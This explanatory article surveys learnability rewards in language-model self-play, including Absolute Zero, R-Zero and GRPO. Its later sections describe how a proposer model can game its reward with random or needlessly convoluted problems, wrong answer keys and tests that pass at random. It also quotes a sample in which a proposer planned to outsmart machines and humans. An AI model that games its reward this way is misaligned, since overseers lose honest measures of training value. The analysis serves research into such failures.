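# Learnability rewards in language-model self-play: how they are gamed, why the problems become narrow, and what grounding changes

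## Self-play between a problem proposer and a solver

Self-play trains a model on experience that it produces itself. The best-known examples are game programs such as AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves. In self-play for language models, one model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, learns by attempting them. Often both are the same network under two different prompts. The solver can be rewarded for right answers, but the proposer's reward is harder to choose because nobody knows in advance which problems will teach the solver something. Many systems reward the proposer for problems that the solver gets right some of the time. Researchers disagree about how well this works, and most of their evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026 on fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

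### Learning from answers that a program can check

The solver usually learns by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts are scored, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name RLVR for reinforcement learning in which a verifier provides the score. A verifier is a program that checks the response, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running tests on code. It replaces the reward model of earlier methods, a neural network that predicts what human raters would prefer.

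Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure. Reward models are easy to fool this way, and with a neural judge, extra length or tidy formatting can be enough. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On the length examples, GPT-4o-Mini preferred the right response only 24% of the time, and 66% when it had an explicit rubric. A verifier isn't swayed by length, formatting or tone, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a solution can still pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests.

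*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes exploration as the main difficulty of RLVR because, although the reward is less noisy than human preference, the model may seldom find a response that earns it. How much this rarity matters depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The solver attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average.

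Take a group of eight attempts, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none exist | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none exist |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Some training methods, including DAPO, discard these groups of attempts, as *NGRPO* (2025) describes.

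Problems that the solver almost always or almost never solves are nearly as bad. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study group size. For eight attempts, the probability is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and about 8% at p = 0.01. According to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), when a very hard problem does yield a success, the update is noisy because it depends on one or two lucky attempts.

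Many papers measure the solver by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, as well as by its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1). A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Training can move the two measures in opposite directions. In experiments by Plyusov and colleagues, groups of eight attempts gave better pass@1 than groups of two but worse pass@256. They attribute this to the update reinforcing whichever correct solutions appeared in the group, which can reduce the probability of rarer correct solutions that didn't. *DeepSeekMath* had already found that its training improved majority-vote accuracy but left pass@k unchanged, which suggests that the model became more reliable at things it could already do. Whether longer training can extend what a model can do is still an open question.

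### Why let a model write its own problems

RLVR needs a steady supply of problems with checkable answers. Most training tasks have to be created from scratch, often by hand, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that human curation can keep up as models improve. They also speculate that a system better than people at reasoning would have little to learn from problems that people set.

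Another motive for self-play is that some problems are too hard for a model to learn from directly. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) gathered competition mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training directly on these problems produced only marginal improvement, as expected from the arithmetic above. But a model that can't solve a hard calculus question may still be able to write easy exercises on the chain rule, and training on those exercises might help it solve the hard question.

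These motives require different things of the proposer. It can relieve a shortage of problems by producing many valid ones. But if the solver is stuck on a particular set of problems, the proposer has to write exercises that help with that set, and it could produce many valid problems without writing any that do.

### Alice and Bob

Rewarding one agent for setting tasks for another is an older idea than language-model self-play. Zhao and colleagues trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, and both they and Sundaram's group cite *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). That paper splits one agent in a simulated world into two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice moves around, perhaps flips a light switch or opens a door, and then stops. Bob has to undo what Alice did or, if the world resets, repeat it.

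Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the time Bob takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ·max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the time Alice took. Alice gains when Bob is slow but loses reward for the time she takes herself, so her best choice is the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. As Bob improves, that task gets harder. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in small worlds with finitely many states and deterministic moves, the game can reach equilibrium only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. Language models don't meet the assumptions of that argument.

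Both rewards depend only on what happens in the game. Bob also practised a separate target task, such as reaching a flag in a maze, for an external reward, and self-play helped Bob learn it faster. Alice took no part in the target task and received no reward for Bob's progress on it.

Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, which guarantees that the task is possible when Bob has to repeat it in a reset environment. A language model that proposes problems lacks this safeguard, so it can write a problem that has no solution or attach a wrong answer to a good problem.

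### One round of Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by having a computer program produce the answers. Their system, which they released in May 2025, uses no human-written problems. Its only seed is a trivial Python function that returns its own input. Every problem comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Hiding a different part gives a different kind of task:

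- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some input–output pairs and a short description and writes the program.

A round starts with the model as proposer. For deduction and abduction, the model receives six earlier triplets from a stored collection, along with an instruction to produce something different, and writes a new program and an input. A Python executor then runs the program on the input. The proposal fails if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden module such as `random`, or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, the returned value becomes the output of the triplet and determines the answer key, so the model doesn't have to know the answer to its own problem.

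For induction tasks, the model instead receives a program from the collection and writes new inputs and a description, and Python computes the outputs. The solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also reproduce the other half, which makes it harder to pass by hard-coding the examples.

The same model then attempts the problems under a solver prompt, and Python checks the answers. For abduction, any input that gives the right output counts as correct. In one published case, the program searched a list for consecutive elements that added up to a target, and the solver had to find an input that made it return 1. After rejecting [1, 2] and a few others, the solver settled on [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the answer was still correct.

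To calculate the proposer's reward, the system samples eight attempts at a new problem and measures the solve rate s, the share that are correct. The proposer earns nothing if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise earns more the lower s is. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. Either role loses a point for badly formatted output, which for the proposer includes an invalid program. Valid deduction and abduction triplets are stored even when they earned the proposer nothing, so the reward influences what the model proposes later but doesn't filter what the solver practises on.

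Both sets of rewards then update a single set of weights. Absolute Zero compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same role and task type (six averages in all), whereas GRPO would compare it with other attempts at the same problem. A failed attempt at an unsolvable problem therefore scores below average and still changes the weights, but it only makes that particular answer less likely, since there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

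The main result, as of 2025, came from a 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open programming model. Its average score over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, with the two fields weighted equally, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems, used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6.

That comparison somewhat favors Absolute Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same starting point. In mathematics alone, the coder version scored 39.1, below several models trained on mathematics problems, the best of which scored 45.8. But it had gained 15.2 points in mathematics from training only on small Python puzzles, while models trained on curated coding problems had gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

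The proposer's reward probably accounts for little of this improvement. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which only the solver learned, while the proposer role received no training of its own. This version scored 45.4, compared with 39.8 for the plain model and 46.8 for the full system. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came without any reward for good problems, and Zhao and colleagues write that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor.

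Later comparisons on newer models show smaller gains. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that Absolute Zero raises Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 46.9 on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 49.9 to 52.8. They also note that such self-play methods often plateau early and sometimes get worse with further training.

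### Two meanings of "grounded"

The rewards in this literature differ in how much they rely on information from outside the models. An intrinsic reward depends only on the models' own behaviour, with no outside task or answer. R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, has no executor and uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. An execution-checked reward uses answers that a program computes. A progress reward gives the proposer credit for how much the solver improves its score on problems from outside the loop after training on the proposed problems.

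Papers use the word "grounded" both for rewards checked by running code and for rewards based on the solver's measured progress. Zhao and colleagues call their Python executor a grounded environment, and the Qwen3 comparison follows them, calling Absolute Zero "grounded" self-play and R-Zero "ungrounded". Sundaram and colleagues reserve the word for progress rewards and class Absolute Zero's proposer reward, which depends on the solve rate, as an intrinsic or proxy reward. Both descriptions of Absolute Zero are accurate, because running Python can establish what a program outputs but not whether predicting that output is useful practice for anything else.

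In Sundaram and colleagues' system, the proposer writes both the question and the answer, and no program checks either. The proposer earns a reward only when a solver trained on its problems improves on a fixed set of hard mathematics problems that the proposer never sees.

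## What a learnability reward measures

A learnability reward scores a proposed problem using only the solver's solve rate on it, s. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites seven earlier self-play methods for language models and observes that they generally reward problems this way. The methods differ in which solve rate earns the highest reward.

### Three formulas

Absolute Zero uses 1 − s, except that a problem with no correct attempts earns 0. R-Zero uses 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which rises linearly from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at s = 1. The third common form is s(1 − s), the variance of an outcome that counts 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which measures how unpredictable the result of an attempt is. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) calls this variance "learnability" and uses it to choose among existing questions. The variance also appears in proposer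 rewards. According to Yu and colleagues, a system called SPICE uses a bell curve that peaks at a variance of 0.25, the value at s = 0.5.

For a problem that the solver attempts eight times, the formulas give:

| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero: 1 − s | R-Zero's formula | Variance: s(1 − s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.109 |

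Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the most to the hardest problems that the solver solves at least once. With eight attempts per problem, a problem solved once earns seven times as much as one solved seven times, and 1.75 times as much as one solved four times. The other two formulas are highest at a 50% solve rate and give the same reward for 1 of 8 as for 7 of 8. They differ in how sharply the reward drops away from 50%. At 2 of 8, R-Zero's formula gives half its maximum and the variance gives three quarters.

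*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also defines s differently from *Absolute Zero*. It samples ten answers from the solver, uses the most common one as the answer key, and sets s to the share of answers that match it. The proposer's own answer is not used in the reward, so s measures consensus among the solver's answers. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, s is 1 and the problem looks mastered. If it gives ten different answers, s is 0.1 rather than 0, because the answer used as the key always matches itself.

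When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the majority answers, 79% were right after the first round of training and 63% after the third. A reward near 1 means that about half of the solver's answers agree, but the answer they agree on may be wrong, so the solver may be right much less than half of the time.

R-Zero also subtracts a repetition penalty from the difficulty score, equal to the share of the batch taken up by similarly worded questions. It then selects the solver's training questions from 8,000 candidates, keeping those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Difficulty therefore influences both what the proposer learns to write and what the solver trains on, whereas in Absolute Zero it influences only what the proposer learns to write.

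*Skill Self-Play* (July 2026) uses R-Zero's formula as a "medium-difficulty score" but adds a quality filter, because a proposer can also score well with ill-posed problems.

### How the number of attempts changes the target

The solve rate that the system observes is only an estimate. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the true solve rate, and that the system samples k attempts. With Absolute Zero's formula, the expected reward follows in three steps:

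1. On average s equals p, so 1 − s would average 1 − p if there were no exceptions.
2. The exception at s = 1 changes nothing, since 1 − s is already 0 there.
3. The exception at s = 0 takes away a reward of 1, and it applies whenever all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k.

The expected reward is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k − p. Setting its derivative to zero gives k(1 − p)^(k−1) = 1, so the reward peaks at p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)). That is about 0.26 for 8 attempts, 0.11 for 32 and 0.04 for 128.

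| True solve rate p | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right 11% of the time earns as much on average as one it gets right half the time. The number of attempts therefore implicitly affects which difficulty earns the most. Raising it to make the estimates less noisy also moves the target towards harder problems. With unlimited attempts there would be no best solve rate, because the reward would keep rising as the solve rate approached zero.

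The other formulas don't have this problem. The expected value of s(1 − s) is (1 − 1/k)·p(1 − p), which has the same shape for every k. R-Zero's formula is symmetric around 50%, so its peak also stays there if s is an ordinary solve rate. Noise lowers the peak, though, so with eight attempts, a problem with a true solve rate of 50% earns 0.73 on average rather than 1.

### Do mixed results favour a 50% solve rate?

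The argument for rewarding learnability depends on three claims, all of which must hold for the reward to work as intended. The first is that a mixture of right and wrong answers gives training a gradient, a direction in which to change the solver's parameters. The second is that following the gradient makes the solver better at the problem. The third is that getting better at this problem makes it better at others.

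The claim about gradients is the safest, because only groups with both correct and incorrect answers contribute to a GRPO update, and the changes Absolute Zero makes after failures on an unsolvable problem cancel out on average.

This explains why the reward should be zero at s = 0 and s = 1, but not why 50% should be better than 25%. *LearnAlign* (2025), which selects training data for reinforcement learning, gives an intuitive reason: a useful problem needs both correct answers to learn from, which the solver produces at rate p, and room to improve, which is 1 − p.

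Foster and colleagues try to prove something similar. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Assuming that certain terms are uncorrelated, they show that this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Because this is an upper bound, problems with very low learnability are guaranteed to bring little improvement, but problems with high learnability might bring little as well.

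The bound doesn't even favour 50% under standard GRPO. Foster and colleagues show that dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the dependence on p(1 − p). If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the mean squared advantage is 1. If four are correct, every advantage is +1 or −1, and the mean square is again 1. The solve rate then affects only how often a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, which for groups of eight is 99% of the time at p = 0.5 and 91% at p = 0.26. Foster and colleagues note that several efforts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero model worked much better without the division. Without it, the bound does favour 50%, but at p = 0.26 it is still 77% of its maximum.

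Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target differently. They use the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the current solver and an optimal one. The optimal solver maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from the starting model. Drawing on work that includes *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they state that this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a lower bound that is largest at p = 0.5.

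I̶n̶ practice this argument is weak.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* also gives an exact expression for the distance, which for a right-or-wrong reward is ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. The variance term approximates this well only when β is large. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the exact distance is 4.3, but the variance term, supposedly a minimum, is 12.5. At β = 0.1, the exact distance peaks near p = 0.1, and for smaller β it peaks at still harder problems. A solver that is far from the optimum won't necessarily cover much of that distance in one training step.

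Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested the 50% target. In Absolute Zero's code, they replaced 1 − s with R-Zero's formula but kept the zero reward at s = 0 and s = 1. By the calculation above, this moves the best-rewarded solve rate from about 26% to 50% with eight attempts. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of that system.

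Chance could account for some of a difference as small as 2%, and the test covers only one framework. It also doesn't test R-Zero's reward exactly, because s here is the share of answers that Python marks correct, not agreement with a majority. Still, if 50% were clearly the best difficulty for learning, the change should have helped. Work on choosing among existing problems doesn't agree on 50% either. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares training on different tenths of a dataset, chosen by the starting model's solve rate, and its title indicates that the hard ones worked best.

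### Does a gradient lead to learning?

The best evidence that it does comes from Foster and colleagues' experiments training models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on human-written mathematics questions. At each training step, the researchers drew about four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained it on those with the highest s(1 − s).

With PPO on competition problems, final test accuracy was 21.8%, against 19.1% for ordinary training, and the model reached the ordinary run's best score in 2.5 times fewer steps. With GRPO on 57,000 questions, accuracy was 37.1%, against 35.5%, and the speed-up was 1.5 times. The extra sampling made each PPO step about a quarter slower, so most of the PPO speed-up remained.

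These gains had limits. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selecting learnable questions didn't improve the ratio of test to training accuracy. Foster and colleagues also tried to improve Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. They found many highly learnable questions, but training on them barely helped. They suggest that the model may have run out of capacity, begun to overfit, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones.

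Their example of a question that breaks the link is "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" A solver that guesses will be right half the time, so the question gets the maximum score from both R-Zero's formula and the variance. The solver can memorise the answer key if it is fixed, but has nothing to learn if the coin is flipped afresh each time.

Questions like this are rare in a dataset that people wrote to teach or test mathematics. Foster and colleagues used learnability to choose among questions that were already sensible and mostly had correct answers. Their results are less relevant to self-play than they might seem, because a proposer trained on the same score can write anything, including questions that no one would have put in the dataset.

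Chae and colleagues compared 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models with their starting models, using pass@k on two coding benchmarks and the AIME mathematics competition. The trained models did better when k was small but worse when k was large. This would be expected if training mostly makes the solver more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. However, the drop at large k wasn't statistically significant, and Chae and colleagues think self-play may preserve the starting model's range better than ordinary RLVR does.

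Chae and colleagues also argue theoretically that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its starting model. Training reweights answers that the model already produces, so an answer with zero probability keeps zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability. They therefore also limit how much the combined probability of answers below a small threshold can grow in one step, but it can still grow over hundreds of steps. The argument also treats training as reweighting the answers to each problem separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that all problems share and can make an answer more likely even if the model has never sampled it.

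### Does learning on one problem help with others?

None of the three formulas contains any information about other problems. Two problems with a solve rate of 50% earn the same reward even if only one exercises a skill that matters for the target problems. This is the main objection to solve-rate rewards in *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a reward based on gradients. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes R-Zero's score in a system that learns to use tools on images. It argues that the solver's uncertainty is an indirect and often unreliable guide to whether a question teaches tool use.

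One way to measure how much the reward contributes is to switch it off and let an untrained proposer write the problems. *CompassPlay* includes this comparison for Absolute Zero's setup with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. All the training problems are coding problems, so mathematics tests whether the learning transfers:

| | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
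| Only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Proposer also trained with 1 − s | 56.9 | 47.7 |

The difficulty reward added 1.9 points in coding, on benchmarks that partly resemble the proposed problems, and nothing in mathematics. The small difference in mathematics means little, because the solver-only figures come from a single run and the others vary by about a point between runs. The solver still gained 7.5 points in mathematics with no reward for the proposer. Practice on self-written coding problems clearly transfers to mathematics, but these results give no sign that rewarding difficulty improves the transfer.

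R-Zero's results are more favourable to training the proposer. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 42.6 before training, 45.0 after training on an untrained proposer's questions and 49.9 with the full method. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 48.6, 52.1 and 53.7. So training the proposer accounts for about two thirds of the smaller model's improvement and one third of the larger one's.

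It is less clear that the difficulty score caused the gain. When Huang and colleagues removed the repetition penalty but kept the difficulty score, the smaller model did little better than with an untrained proposer. Its mathematics average was 45.8, less than a point higher. On general reasoning benchmarks, it scored 28.7, compared with 28.5 with an untrained proposer and 31.2 with the full method. The difficulty score may still be necessary for the gain, since they didn't test the penalty by itself.

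R-Zero's proposer learned to write harder questions. A fixed version of the solver got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third round's, graded against GPT-4o's answers. Chae and colleagues likewise found that Absolute Zero's proposer wrote harder problems as training progressed. So a failure to optimise the reward doesn't fully explain the weak results.

### Difficulty, learning progress and usefulness

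Papers often use "learnability" for several things that can come apart:

- **Difficulty** is how often the solver fails, or 1 − p. Absolute Zero's reward is an estimate of difficulty with a cut-off for problems that the solver never gets right.
- **Learnability**, in the sense of p(1 − p), is how uncertain the outcome of an attempt is.
- **Learning progress** is how much the solver improves through practice, which requires a measurement before training and another afterwards.
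- **Usefulness for a target** is how much practice on the problem improves the solver's results on other problems that someone has chosen in advance.

Learning progress is an old idea in research on artificial curiosity, notably in work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can get stuck watching television static, which always stays unpredictable. Rewarding learning progress, measured as a fall in prediction error, avoids this because the error on static never falls. The coin-flip question poses the same problem for a solver, since its outcome is as uncertain as possible but practice produces no general improvement.

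The Absolute Zero paper blurs this distinction. It describes the system as proposing tasks that maximise its "learning progress", and defines the learnability reward as capturing the expected improvement from training on a task. But the reward formula uses only the current solve rate. Two problems with the same solve rate would get the same reward, even if the solver is about to master one and has been stuck on the other for a hundred steps.

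Learning progress doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Suppose the target is a set of hard calculus questions, and the solver has a 50% solve rate both on chain-rule exercises and on puzzles about reversing strings in Python. It might improve equally fast on both, but the chain-rule exercises are more likely to help with the calculus. An easier exercise, with a solve rate of 90%, might help even more if it covers a step the solver keeps getting wrong, but all three formulas would rank it below the string puzzles. Sundaram and colleagues reward usefulness directly by measuring improvement on the target problems. *CompassPlay* also calls this learning progress, although it is measured on different problems from the ones the solver practised.

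The main advantage of a learnability reward is that it takes little compute. Eight or ten attempts are enough to score a problem, and the system can often reuse attempts that the solver makes anyway. Measuring progress instead means training the solver and testing it again, and a single problem rarely changes the solver enough for the test to show a difference.

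## How a proposer earns reward with useless problems

A proposer is gaming its reward when training raises the reward but not the training value of its problems (how useful they are for the target problems). Any imperfect reward will sometimes score a useless problem highly, so one such problem isn't gaming. It becomes gaming when the proposer writes more and more of them because they score highly. This requires no intention to cheat, since reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely.

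A strict test for gaming would compare two batches of problems, one from the current proposer and one from an earlier version. The current solver attempts both batches, which gives each a learnability reward, and then a separate copy of the solver trains on each batch. If the current proposer's batch earns a higher reward but the copy trained on it does no better on the target problems, the proposer has been gaming its reward. Both copies have to start from the same solver because a solver has less left to learn as it improves, so it can gain less from training later in a run even without gaming. A rougher test compares whole training runs that use different proposer rewards.

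### Which high-scoring problems are useless?

All four problems in this table earn a high reward from at least one of the usual formulas, but only one is useful. The verifier could be Python or Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check.

| Problem | Solve rate | Absolute Zero's formula | R-Zero's formula | Useful practice? | Does a verifier stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
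| Guess a hidden coin flip | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | No | Usually |
| Match a wrong answer key | 1/32 | 0.97 | 0.06 | No, harmful | Yes |
| Trace a needlessly convoluted program | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | Little | No |
| Solve a hard exercise in a skill the solver needs | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | Yes | No |

Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer a higher reward for a hidden roll of a four-sided die than for the coin flip. The solver guesses the roll correctly a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is 0.65, almost exactly the highest average possible at any success rate. In both cases, training reinforces whichever guess was right, and the next flip or roll is just as likely to reinforce any other guess.

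Absolute Zero blocks the literal version of this by running each program twice and banning modules such as `random`. Running the program twice wouldn't be enough alone, since two fair coin flips agree half the time. A program can pass both runs and still be ambiguous in other ways.

These checks also can't stop a program that is deterministic but too hard for the solver to predict. Suppose a function adds 12,345 to a whole number, raises the result to the 50th power, takes the remainder after division by 1,000,003, and then takes the remainder of that after division by 4. The solver has to find an input that gives the output 3. About a quarter of all inputs work, so a solver that can't do the arithmetic can still guess correctly about a quarter of the time. The program passes the checks because it uses no forbidden module and always gives the same output for a given input, and it earns the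 proposer almost as much reward as the four-sided die.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar trick in a system where one role inserts bugs into real software and another repairs them. If the bug-writer can edit the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the probability that earns the most reward, around 0.2 in that system. If the rules require repeatable tests, the test can pass or fail based on a pseudo-random number computed from the text of the submitted code. The same repair then always gets the same result, but which repairs pass is still arbitrary. If the tests are fixed, the bug-writer can hide a random failure in the program itself and obfuscate the code enough that the solver can't find it.

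These strategies are theoretical, and the same paper notes that even a very capable proposer might not find them if it doesn't understand its setting. It recommends basing problems on real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. These measures deliberately keep the proposer from reaching the best strategy for the game, which a player should search for in chess or Go.

Wrong answer keys are a more ordinary danger. If a proposer writes its own key and makes a mistake, the solver's correct answers count as failures. If one of the solver's 32 attempts happens to contain the same mistake, Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.97. Under GRPO, that attempt would have an advantage of +5.57 and each of the others would have −0.18, so training would push the solver towards the error.

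More attempts raise the proposer's average reward for a problem with a wrong answer key, as they do for any problem the solver rarely gets right. If each attempt has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the wrong key, the average reward is 0.19 with eight attempts and 0.61 with 32.

Verifiers are good at preventing a proposer from earning reward with incorrect problems. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answer, so the proposer can't put a wrong one in the answer key. In Lean, a false theorem has no valid proof, so every attempt fails and the proposer earns nothing. But Lean does accept theorems with contradictory premises, because anything follows from a contradiction. A proposer could therefore write a theorem that is difficult only because the contradiction is hard to find.

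The last two problems in the table both have correct answers, so a verifier can't distinguish them, and neither can a reward based on the solve rate. The hard exercise isn't an example of gaming, even if it earns a high reward.

A proposer can make a problem harder in many ways without making it better practice. It can chain together six unrelated questions, each of which the solver gets right 80% of the time, and require all six answers, which lowers the solve rate to 26%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* gives the example of long multiplication, where the proposer keeps adding digits as the solver improves. The solver learns something at first. Eventually it stops improving, but the proposer can still get its preferred solve rate by adjusting the number of digits.

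Problems that look too easy or badly written can still be useful for training. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some of Absolute Zero's programs contained variables that gave away information about the answer. They expected these problems to waste computation, but when they removed the variables, performance on the self-play tasks fell. They also tried removing comments from programs to make the problems harder, and performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments may have given hints that made otherwise impossible problems solvable.

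### The noisy TV

Researchers found the same weakness in curious agents long before language-model self-play. They call the television-static example the "noisy TV" problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's 1991 work.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents a curiosity reward for failing to predict the results of their own actions. This reward normally draws an agent towards unfamiliar places. In a maze with nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

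The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Even a perfect predictor would keep making errors about the next channel, so an agent could keep earning a curiosity reward by switching channels. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching such a television as reward hacking, because the agent maximises its reward without gaining useful information.

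The problem is still a standard test for curiosity rewards. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of a 30-by-30 grid shows the agent 200 new random bits on every visit. The paper again proposes rewarding learning progress as the remedy.

Burda and colleagues didn't see the problem in their experiments on games, so they built an example. They suggest that curiosity works well in many games because designers arrange them to lead players through the task. Self-play has no such designer, so a proposer can create noisy TVs. Burda and colleagues also point out that an environment that isn't random has the same effect if the agent's model is too weak to predict it, as with the remainder puzzle above.

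### Deliberately convoluted programs

The Absolute Zero paper includes a sample from step 132 of a Llama-3.1-8B run in which the proposer wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output would be extremely hard to deduce. It wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and present it as a safety concern, but they don't discuss it as reward hacking.

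The sample is weak evidence that the reward caused this behaviour. The proposer's prompt already calls for a program that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning", describes the problem as an IQ test, and lists difficulty among the judging criteria. A model could write such a plan just by taking these instructions too far. The sample also contains only the plan, so there is no program to test for training value.

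Zhao and colleagues also compared the proposer's programs in induction tasks with the solver's own versions. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 points higher on a measure of cognitive complexity. They interpret this as a sign that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted than necessary. But the difference is small, since a single extra `if` statement adds at least a full point. Complexity also rose during training, as expected if the proposer is setting harder problems for a better solver.

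A clearer shortcut appeared in an attempt to make problems harder by building new programs out of old ones. The proposer had to write a function f that used an existing function g, but it often made f simply return g(x), which met the requirement without adding any difficulty. This shortcut exploited a rule about the program's form, though, and wouldn't have earned any extra learnability reward.

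*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) points to earlier signs of the problem in two theorem-proving systems. STP (2025) used hand-designed filters to remove inelegant and artificially complicated conjectures. In Minimo (2024), the proposer tended to write longer conjectures instead of deeper ones.

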